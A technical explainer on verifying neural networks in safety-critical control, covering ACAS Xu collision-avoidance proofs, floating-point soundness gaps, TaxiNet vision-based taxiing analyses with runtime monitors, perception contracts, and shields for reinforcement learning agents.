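In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table's values. Each network covers one previous advisory and one range of times until the aircraft are at the same altitude. It has six layers of 50 neurons and 13,305 adjustable numbers, which take up about 53 kilobytes, so all 45 networks fit into 2.4 megabytes.

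The networks don't reproduce the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues compared five of them with the table at every relevant entry. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99% of states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where it calls for a turn.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. If 95% of the entries are "clear of conflict", a network that is right on 97% of those and 60% of the rest agrees with the table 95% of the time. Some disagreements are harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one, but the figure counts them the same as a turn in the wrong direction.

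### Proofs about single decisions

These networks became the standard test for neural network verification after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used them to evaluate a new solver. The solver looks for an input that violates a property, and it proves the property if it can show that no such input exists.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method for solving systems of linear inequalities, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. A network without ReLU units would be such a system. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that, to handle these units, the solver treats the value before each unit, $x^b$, and the value after it, $x^f$, as separate variables. It temporarily allows violations of $x^f = \max(0, x^b)$, then repairs them one at a time. If repairs aren't enough, it splits the problem into two cases.

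A simple example is a network with an input $x$ between −1 and 1, a unit $f = \max(0, x)$ and an output $f - x$. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, the solver searches for a case where it does. It might first try $x = -1$ and $f = 5$, which satisfies all the linear conditions but not the unit's definition, since $f$ should be 0. It can then split the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, then $f = x$ and the output is 0. If $x < 0$, then $f = 0$ and the output is $-x$, which is at most 1. Neither case violates the property, so it holds. A network with 300 units could in principle require $2^{300}$ cases, but the solver can usually rule out most of them without checking each one.

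Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the collision avoidance networks. One requires the network to output a turn command if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They checked the properties on some of the 45 networks, and their solver handled networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

Nine years later, Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties against the five original tables and found actual table entries that violated four of them. A network proved to satisfy one of these four properties may therefore differ from the table it was meant to copy, or the table may have a fault that the network lacks. The proof can't determine which, because someone first has to decide whether the table or the property is the specification.

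### Collisions in closed loop

The most important property, that the aircraft do not collide, is not among the ten. Bak and Tran set out to prove it for the early prototype networks under conditions that favoured the system. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

The analysis worked backwards from all possible near collisions, divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, it calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there. It repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the group was unreachable. If the path led back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the analysis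 had found an encounter that ends in a near collision.

To keep the calculation finite, Bak and Tran rounded the inputs, for example to the nearest 500 feet, before running the networks. They then replayed each bad encounter on the original networks without rounding. They usually found the first confirmed collision in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the drone flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder comes from behind at 1,100. The published starting positions and speeds imply that the two would pass about 4,260 feet apart if neither turned. When the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the network selects a weak right turn. It keeps selecting right turns, weak or strong, for the next 54 seconds. The drone turns through nearly 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

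In another encounter, the intruder flies more slowly, at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right as the intruder passes directly behind the drone and the angle describing the intruder's position jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

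They also ran random simulations, in batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. Each batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there was only one near collision in about 14 batches. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no near collision involved a drone faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. The simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly, so these rates don't apply to real traffic. The results show, however, that a very large random test can miss a rare kind of failure.

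Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises), after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. For drones at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, so a designer relying on it has to build that rounding into the aircraft.

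### Why safe decisions do not add up

A proof about a single decision shows that the network's advisory $N(s)$ is acceptable in every situation $s$ from some set $X$, but it doesn't model the aircraft's motion. For example, a controller that orders a weak left turn one second and a weak right turn the next satisfies the property that an intruder ahead always triggers a turn. But the drone's heading never changes by more than 1.5 degrees, so it flies almost straight into the intruder.

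One second after a decision, the aircraft may also be in a state outside $X$, where the property doesn't apply. The previous advisory has changed too, so the system may now use a different network, possibly one on which nobody checked the property. A property about intruders ahead doesn't cover the tail chase, in which the danger came from behind.

To prove a whole encounter safe, engineers need a set of states $S$ that contains every permitted start and no collision, and from which the system never leaves. If $F(s,a)$ is the state one second after advisory $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

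$$\forall s \in S,\quad F(s, N(s)) \in S.$$

By induction, a system that starts in $S$ is still in $S$ after any whole number of seconds. Motion within each second needs a separate argument. Under this condition, a weak right turn is acceptable only if the system stays safe when *this network* keeps steering from the resulting state. In the tail chase, the drone was on a path to collision from the start, although each of the dozens of small turns looked unremarkable.

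Finding $S$ is the difficult part. Jeannin and colleagues found one by hand, for vertical advisories and a simple model of flight. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proposes a way to reuse such results for networks. Engineers first prove that any controller whose outputs stay within a certain envelope is safe for unlimited time. A network verifier then only has to show that the network stays within the envelope, which is again a property of single decisions. This property differs from the ten properties because the envelope comes from a proof about motion.

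### A network with the table as a fallback

If a network sometimes departs from a trusted table, engineers can keep the table for the places where it does. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed such a hybrid. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. For each box, they tried to prove that the network never gives an advisory that the table doesn't give at one of the corners:

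$$\text{decisions}_{\text{network}}(\text{box}) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{\text{table}}(\text{box}).$$

A fast program that computes conservative bounds settled most of the boxes, and Reluplex and a similar solver worked on the rest. The designers kept the table entries for any box where a proof failed. In flight, a simple check identifies the current box, and the system uses either the network or the stored entries. The designers therefore decide before flight where to trust the network, whereas a Simplex monitor reacts to the aircraft's present danger.

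Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes. In a later talk, *CertifAI* (2023), team member Claire Pagetti reported that the proof succeeded for 84% of the boxes with the original networks and for 90 to 94% with networks trained in other ways. With varying speeds, there are nearly 37 million boxes. The proof succeeded for 93.4% of them with the best network after 29 days of computing, which leaves about 2.4 million boxes for the table.

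Published figures for the memory saved are hard to reconcile. Christensen and colleagues report that one version needs 122 megabytes for the networks and only 162 kilobytes for the stored boxes. Boniol and colleagues cite at least 65 megabytes per table, nearly all of it for the fallback. Both are far below the original table's 4 gigabytes, but that comparison overstates the saving. The proved design covers only fixed speeds and equal altitudes, and that part of the original table takes up only about 3.3 megabytes. The large saving depends on extending the design to all speeds and altitudes.

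Several things remain unproved. In 13% of the boxes, the table's advisory differs between corners, and the network passes if it gives any of the corners' advisories. It may therefore give either a strong left or a strong right turn anywhere in a box whose corners include both. The choice of speeds rests on the designers' judgement that slower aircraft mostly lead to similar decisions. Most importantly, a hybrid that copies the table perfectly is only as safe as the table. Bak and Tran analysed the networks alone, so we don't know how many of the collisions they found would also happen with the table.

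*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau et al., 2022) describes how such a design might pass certification, based on a draft aviation standard that could still change. In an earlier talk about an industry group's work, Pagetti described this case as the simplest situation because the table provides a "golden truth" (*DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, 2022).

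Christensen and colleagues built an open-source version for two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. The networks were right on at least 97% of the points, and the turning system shrank almost a thousandfold. Unlike the proof for whole boxes, this check does not cover inputs between the grid points. The tables for the full ACAS X standards are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones the team compressed.

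Rounding every input to the nearest grid point would close the first gap, because the network would then receive only inputs that someone had checked. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposed this rounding as a general method for networks with few inputs and tested it on networks of the ACAS Xu type.

But if the inputs are rounded anyway, the network may be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables with decision diagrams, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and store identical branches only once. Each 944-megabyte table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes and still gave the same advisory for every state. Leaving out the costs accounts for about a factor of ten in the reduction. The system needs those costs to weigh several intruders against one another, so the diagrams work only for one intruder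 at a time.

### Rounding errors

Deployed networks round at every step, so even the order of the operations can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding loses the 1. If it subtracts 100,000,000 from 100,000,000 before adding the 1, it gets 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof. They found inputs on which a network failed even though a verifier had certified it as robust there, and they built networks for which another verifier gave wrong results. They propose that verifiers either model every rounding step exactly or use bounds wide enough to include all possible rounding errors, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations.

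A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may still prove a property that the deployed network lacks. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the deployed network's output may differ from the exact output that the verifier bounds, because it depends on the precision and order of operations on the hardware. The order can even vary from run to run. They built networks that behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. A proof has to cover the environment in which the network will run, which they argue takes much more computation.

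These networks were built to deceive, and a network trained without that aim is less likely to fail in this way. A safety margin also helps. Pagetti's group generates aircraft code from trained networks and finds that its outputs match the original to about one part in a million. If a proof shows that the best advisory beats the next by clearly more than that, rounding of that size can't change the decision. However, the one-in-a-million figure was measured on test inputs, not proved. Damour and colleagues also note that the table's scores for different advisories are nearly equal at very short range, so the margin is smallest when the aircraft are closest.

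If inputs are rounded to the table's grid, engineers could avoid the problem by using the processor the aircraft will carry to run the network on all 450 million states. On the slowest board that Boniol and colleagues timed, a run took about half a millisecond on average, so the check would take less than three days. The check would be conclusive as long as the processor always gives the same answer to the same input.

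## An aircraft taxiing by camera

Engineers can run a collision avoidance network on all 450 million states in its table because each input is a short list of numbers, but nobody can run a network that works from camera images on every possible image. TaxiNet, an experimental network developed by Boeing, uses a picture from a camera on the aircraft to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller then uses the two estimates to steer the aircraft along a runway or taxiway.

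One version of TaxiNet takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels, so each one is 216,000 numbers. As with pictures of pedestrians, no one knows how to specify which of them show an aircraft two metres left of the line, because the same position looks different in rain, at dusk or on tarmac with tyre marks. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can easily state what the aircraft should do, but don't fully know under which conditions the network will let it do so.

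### A table in place of the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave the camera and the network out of the proof and put measured error frequencies in their place. They divided positions into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and headings into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images from Boeing and counted how often it gave each answer for each true state. The result is called a confusion matrix. For the heading it looks like this:

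| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the estimated probability that the network reads state $s$ as $\hat s$:

$$\alpha(s,\hat s) = \frac{\text{images of } s \text{ read as } \hat s}{\text{all images of } s}.$$

For example, the network reads a straight heading as left with probability 2,139/7,035, or 30.4%.

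The controller and the aircraft's motion follow fixed rules. For example, if the aircraft seems to be centred and pointing left, the controller turns it right. An aircraft on the centreline that turns right ends up to the right of it and pointing right. Together, the rules and the table form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches a state in which the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line, and so off the taxiway, or more than 35 degrees off its heading.

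PRISM's calculation covers every path through the chain. All the statistical uncertainty is in the table.

### Three mistakes in a row

An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. The published probabilities are enough to work out the risk by hand. With probability 26.6%, a misreading makes the controller turn right when it should go straight. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right, and should turn back. With probability 19.9% it goes straight on instead and ends up far to the right, and with probability 17.2% it goes straight on again and leaves the taxiway. The chance of all three is

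$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 \approx 0.9\%.$$

The equivalent path to the left adds less than 0.01%, because TaxiNet is much better at recognising a left heading than a right one. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect the camera's position is the reason. Developers can therefore also use the table to see where more training images would help most.

To reduce the risk, they added a run-time guard that checks each image before the controller uses the network's answer. They had used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that were associated with large errors. If an image produces one of these patterns, the guard rejects it and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

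The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images, or 17.9%. On the rest, the network was right about the heading 76% of the time instead of 70%, and about the position 66% instead of 62%. These gains compound because leaving the taxiway takes three mistakes, and the guard makes each less likely. The product of their probabilities falls to 0.237 × 0.149 × 0.111, or about 0.4%. The chance of turning too far within three moves also falls, from 1.7% to 0.8%.

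In the model, the guard hardly ever aborts. The probability of ten rejections in a row is $0.179^{10}$, about three in 100 million, or about one in a million over 30 steps.

### Too few images

The probabilities in the table are estimates. Only 629 images show an aircraft far to the right, and the network read 151 of them, or 24%, as centred. A 95% confidence interval for that entry runs from about 21% to 27%. Varying only this entry across that interval moves the 0.9% risk to between 0.87% and 0.96%.

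Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to vary all the entries at once. FACT derives a formula for the risk from the table's probabilities, calculates confidence intervals for those probabilities from the counts, and finds the lowest and highest risk those intervals allow. The formula grows so quickly that FACT could not analyze more than three moves in two hours, whereas PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a model with a horizon of 30.

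To get even that far, they had to treat mistakes that never occurred in the test images as impossible, such as the network reading a far-right aircraft as being on the left. By the rule of three, after 629 images without this mistake, its probability could still be as high as about 0.5%. In the one case where they managed to include such mistakes, the interval barely changed.

The classes also introduce error, because the network may perform worse at one end of a class than at the other. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each probability with an interval that allows for limited data and variation within a class. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate the system's safety, provided the models of the controller and the vehicle do not overstate it either. In their tests on an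 emergency brake, simpler tables sometimes overstated safety.

### When one mistake leads to the next

More images would narrow the intervals but would not fix a more serious weakness. The chain draws a fresh reading at every step, so a mistake in one frame has no effect on the chance of a mistake in the next. Suppose the network misreads 5% of frames. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of two in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If a misreading persists into the next frame with probability 60%, it is

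$$0.05 \times 0.6 = 3\%,$$

twelve times as much. Both networks would have exactly the same confusion matrix, because the matrix counts single images.

Mistakes are likely to persist on a taxiway, because a shadow or a worn stretch of paint stays in view for many frames. If such a cause made the second and third mistakes each 60% likely once the first had happened, the aircraft would leave the taxiway with probability 0.266 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 9.6%, instead of 0.9%.

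(Persistence can also help. When 5% of frames are misread, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 frames is 64% if the mistakes are independent, but only 37% if they persist with probability 60%, because they come in clusters. It does harm where, as here, the danger comes from several mistakes in a row.)

The calculation for the guard is even more sensitive. Two pictures taken a moment apart are nearly identical, so if the guard rejects one, it will probably reject the next. If each rejection has a 60% chance of being followed by another, the probability of ten in a row is $0.179 \times 0.6^9$, or about 0.18%, more than 50,000 times the original figure. Spacing the pictures out would make them less alike, but the aircraft would keep rolling between them, whereas in the model it stays still while the guard takes new pictures.

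Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions, that the test images are independent draws from the images the aircraft will encounter and that their distribution stays fixed. Intervals like those of Cleaveland and colleagues could cover persistence if they were wide enough. In the 5% example, though, the interval would have to reach 60%, and a worst-case analysis would then put the chance of two mistakes in a row at 36% rather than the true 3%.

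### Light and dark

A cheaper remedy is to add the cause of the persistence to the model. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case risk of straying too far from the centreline in 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

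| Light | Risk |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row gives the risk implied by a single table for all images. It is ten times the risk on a bright day and little more than half the risk in the dark. It may be close to the average risk, since equal numbers of bright and dark trips would give 29%. But an airport that knew only the average would have no reason to stop using the system at dusk.

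Watson and colleagues give a cautious bound for when the order of light and dark conditions is unknown. Suppose that, from any permitted starting distribution, every stretch of 20 steps fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves the aircraft in a permitted distribution. Then the probability of a failure in $k$ stretches, in any order, is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For ten stretches at 5% each, the bound is about 40%.

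This approach works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and collected images for. Within each condition, the readings are still assumed to be independent, so a shadow on a bright day is as much of a problem as before.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers a similar network that would straighten an aircraft after landing. A version trained only on afternoon images did much worse at night, with an average squared error of 68.9 compared with 3.3 in the afternoon. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still at least four times the daytime errors. The proposed design has three cameras, each with its own network, but darkness would be a common-cause failure for all three. Paul and colleagues classify the loss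 of all three, or a misleading combined result, as catastrophic.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

Simulating whole runs avoids the problem of persistence, because a shadow stays in the picture for as long as it would in reality. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator with the VerifAI toolkit (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without telling them which images it had been trained on.

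Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The simulated runs lasted 30 seconds and began up to 8 metres from the line, so the team required the aircraft to get within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and then stay there. They varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. (The 0.9% calculated from the table is for an aircraft that starts on the line and makes only three moves, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

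VerifAI records the conditions of every run, which helped the team find the causes. The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in the early morning, when the light was dim. About 1,450 metres along the runway it veered off completely, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings.

The third cause, the aircraft's own shadow, was harder to find. On clear afternoons, performance fluctuated for no obvious reason, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The team noticed that the shadow moves into the picture shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also replayed the failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every time, so errors in the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

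Retraining on the same number of images, drawn from a wide range of conditions, raised the success rate to 82% and reduced runway departures to 3.9%. Spreading the images more evenly over the conditions gave a success rate of 83% and a departure rate of 0.6%. Neither version could handle the crossing runway, so the team trained another with extra images from that area. It succeeded in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%, but it did worse on the rest of the runway. When the team separately added images of the crossing to the training set of the 82% version, its success rate fell to 73%.

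Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough", though TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. Their percentages apply to conditions the team chose, such as rain in a third of runs and an equal chance of every daylight hour. Their diagnosis of the failures is more useful, because the causes would matter at any airport.

### Monitors that slow or stop the aircraft

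If retraining can't make the network reliable enough, engineers can build a Simplex architecture around it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents such a design for Boeing's taxiing system. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without the network. One adds up velocity readings from satellite navigation, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from motion sensors. A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training images.

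A selector continually chooses the position monitor with the most trustworthy estimate, and a second program commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs satisfy those specifications.

Slowing down makes sense because the aircraft has to stop before it leaves the pavement. At 10 metres per second, an aircraft that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it points 10 degrees off the line, it drifts 4.3 metres sideways while braking, compared with 1.1 metres at half the speed. Driving slowly also gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on a runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard.

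The team deliberately used badly trained networks in the trials. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both trials the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can catch a bad network, but we can't estimate a failure rate from a few chosen cases.

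The proofs cover the switching logic but not the accuracy of the monitors' estimates. The monitors are also not fully independent of the network or of each other. Poor light can affect both the network and the image-processing monitor, and the satellite monitor resets its position from the image-processing monitor, so it can inherit that monitor's errors. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, but then it is less clear why the aircraft needs the network when satellite navigation is available.

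Torfah and colleagues build a different kind of monitor, trained on VerifAI's simulations to predict when TaxiNet is about to fail. They suggest giving it inputs such as the weather and the time of day, rather than the camera image or the network's own output, so that the monitor doesn't fail for the same reasons as the network. A learned monitor has its own error rate, which someone has to measure.

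### Perception contracts

Another line of work drops the probabilities and limits how wrong a reading may be. A perception contract gives, for each true state $x$, a set $M(x)$ of acceptable readings. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out its two conditions. Let $h(x,e)$ be the network's reading in state $x$ and environment $e$, let $g$ be the controller, and let $f$ give the next state. For a set $R$ of safe states,

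$$\text{conformance:}\quad h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in R \text{ and all permitted } e,$$

$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R \quad \text{for all } x \in R \text{ and all } y \in M(x).$$

If both hold, a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness without considering any images. The result holds for any sequence of acceptable readings, so it doesn't matter whether mistakes persist.

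The drawback is that *every* reading has to be acceptable. Suppose the steering is provably safe as long as the position is correct to within a metre. TaxiNet's average error on Boeing's test images was 1.185 metres, so it would often violate that contract. A looser contract would be easier to meet, but the controller might not be safe under it. Researchers can also restrict the permitted environments. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) does this for aircraft landing by camera and identifies conditions, such as a low sun, in which safety may fail.

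Conformance remains a statistical claim, because researchers can only check it on data. Miao and colleagues show what happens when it fails. They studied a simulated car that uses cameras to stay in its lane and keep its distance. For each reading, their method estimates the set of states that could have produced it, then acts on the most dangerous one. If the reading is 30 metres and the true distance could be anything from 25 to 35, the car behaves as if it were 25. In 45 scenarios where the original car had been unsafe, the method kept it safe in 33 and increased the driving time by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the failures in the other 12 scenarios to states outside the sets, which a neural network had learned from data.

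Geng, Waite and Turnquist (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, derive error limits that hold with a stated probability. Basic conformal prediction could, for example, sort the errors on 999 test images and take the 990th smallest as the limit. The error on a new image from the same distribution then exceeds that limit with probability at most 1%. Errors are larger in some states than in others, so Geng and colleagues let the limit vary with the state instead of applying the largest limit everywhere. If each reading has a 1% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that at least one of 30 readings does so can be as high as 30%.

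### A model of the pictures

The remaining option is to include the camera images in the proof. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small network that generates the image the camera would capture in a given state. The network has a few extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a fixed range. A verifier can then analyse this network, the controller and the vehicle's motion together. The conditions may take any value in their ranges at every step, so a proof covers both constant and changing lighting.

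For taxiing, they tested only how closely the generated pictures match simulated camera images that the network had not seen in training. The pictures matched better than those from an earlier and much larger image generator. They ran the full verification on an emergency brake instead. With black-and-white pictures from an existing generator, they settled every starting state, either by proof or by finding a failure. An earlier verifier had left 38% undecided. With colour pictures from their own model, they settled just over 80%.

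Akinwande and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the picture model is faithful. They trained the model on a simulator's images, so it also inherits any difference between those images and a real camera's. If the model never draws the aircraft's own shadow, the proof doesn't cover clear afternoons when that shadow is in view.

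## Robots with a verified safety layer

Engineers can write the controller for taxiing along a painted line by hand and leave only the vision to a neural network. Robots with less structured tasks often learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. This trial and error is dangerous because the agent has to make some bad moves before it can learn from the penalties. Even after training, a large penalty for crashing doesn't guarantee that the agent won't crash.

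In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed placing a shield between the agent and the world. From the first step of training onwards, the shield rules out any action that could make an accident unavoidable and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest.

### Computing a shield

Engineers first write a model of the part of the world that matters for safety. It can leave out the rewards and most of what the agent observes, so it can be far smaller than the agent's task. But it must include every outcome that could really happen for each state and action. A program then treats the model as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome.

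Suppose a warehouse robot can ride a conveyor belt with six cells and a shredder at cell 6. The robot can step off onto the floor from cells 1 to 3, but a barrier runs alongside cells 4 and 5. If the robot rides, the belt carries it forward by one or two cells, and the robot can't tell in advance which.

The program works backwards from the accident. From cell 5, the robot can only ride into the shredder. From cell 4, it can only ride to cell 5 or straight to cell 6. A robot in either cell is therefore still intact but can no longer avoid the shredder. From cell 3 the robot can step off, so cell 3 is safe and the calculation ends.

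In general, the program starts with the set $D_0$ of unsafe states and adds to it in rounds:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible outcome in } D_i\}.$$

When the set stops growing, the states outside it form the winning region $W$. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are in $W$. For the belt, this gives:

| Belt cell | Permitted actions |
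|---|---|
| 1 | Ride or step off |
| 2 | Step off |
| 3 | Step off |
| 4 and 5 | None is safe |

The shield blocks riding from cell 2, although the shredder is four cells away, because the belt might carry the robot to cell 4.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank as their example. The tank holds 100 litres, water can enter at up to 2 litres a second and leave at up to 1, and the inlet valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds with the valve open could add six litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain three litres.

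A shielded agent provably never violates the specification as long as the world behaves as the model allows. The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is some world consistent with the model in which the action could lead to a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with an agent that has already been trained. However, if the shield corrects all of the agent's mistakes during training, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place afterward.

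In a simulated driving task, an agent with a shield never crashed and learned faster than an agent without one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. The shield took two seconds to compute.

If the model is wrong, the shield can stop restricting the robot. Suppose the belt carries the robot three cells, from cell 1 to cell 4. The model rules this out, so it counts as a win for the robot in the game, and from then on the shield permits every action. This is logically sound because the theorem applies only to behavior that the model allows. In practice, engineers should have the robot raise an alarm and stop, because it has just observed that its model is wrong.

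### Shields with probabilities

An absolute shield treats a two-cell jump the same whether it happens every minute or once in ten years. If every action carries some small risk, the winning region may be empty. Nils Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), instead use probabilistic model checking to control the risk. PRISM did the same kind of calculation for the taxiing aircraft.

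Let $r_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, $r_0(s)$ is 0 for all other states, and otherwise

$$r_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r_{k-1}(s').$$

The sum for an action is the risk of that action. A simple probabilistic shield permits every action whose risk is below some threshold. If the belt jumps two cells on 5% of rides, riding from cell 2 has a risk of 5%, because on the other 95% the robot reaches cell 3 and can step off. A shield with a 10% threshold permits the ride, and one with a 1% threshold blocks it.

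This calculation assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible after the current action. But a robot that saves time by riding from cell 2 may do so on every trip. Over 20 such trips, its chance of ending up in the shredder is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A threshold on each decision therefore doesn't limit the risk over the robot's working life.

Engineers also need a source for the 5%. Suppose they watch 100 rides and see two long jumps. The best estimate is 2%, so a shield with a threshold of 5% would permit riding from cell 2. But the Clopper-Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is 6.2%, so a shield using this bound would block the ride. The shield's calculation is exact in both cases, but its inputs are statistical claims.

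A realistic model contains many such probabilities. If engineers estimate 1,000 of them with 95% confidence each, about 50 of the bounds could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 are correct, they need 99.995% confidence in each, which raises the rule-of-three bound from $3/n$ to about $9.9/n$. Getting the same bound then takes more than three times as many samples for each probability.

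Like TaxiNet's table, the model may also omit outcomes that never occurred in the samples. If no three-cell jump occurred in 300 rides, the shield would allow riding from cell 1, even though such jumps could still happen on 1% of rides.

The shield also affects which data the robot collects. If the shield blocks riding from cell 2 because the first estimate was too high, the robot gathers no more data about that ride, so the estimate may never improve.

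### Missed obstacles

A shield can only act on the state that its sensors report. Suppose a robot's camera misses an obstacle with probability 0.1% at each decision, independently. The chance of at least one miss in 1,000 decisions is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%,$$

however sound the shield is. At ten decisions a second, that is less than two minutes of driving. Many misses would do no harm, because the robot isn't about to hit anything or sees the obstacle a moment later. Real misses also tend to come in clusters, as misreadings on a taxiway probably do.

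To keep the chance of any miss in 1,000 decisions below 1%, the camera can miss an obstacle in at most about one of every 100,000 decisions. Showing that takes about 300,000 independent tests without a miss.

Experiments with shields often avoid this problem. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, tested a shield on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before it runs out of oxygen. The agent had only the picture on the screen, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator, so it didn't have to infer them from the picture. The shielded agent never violated the specification.

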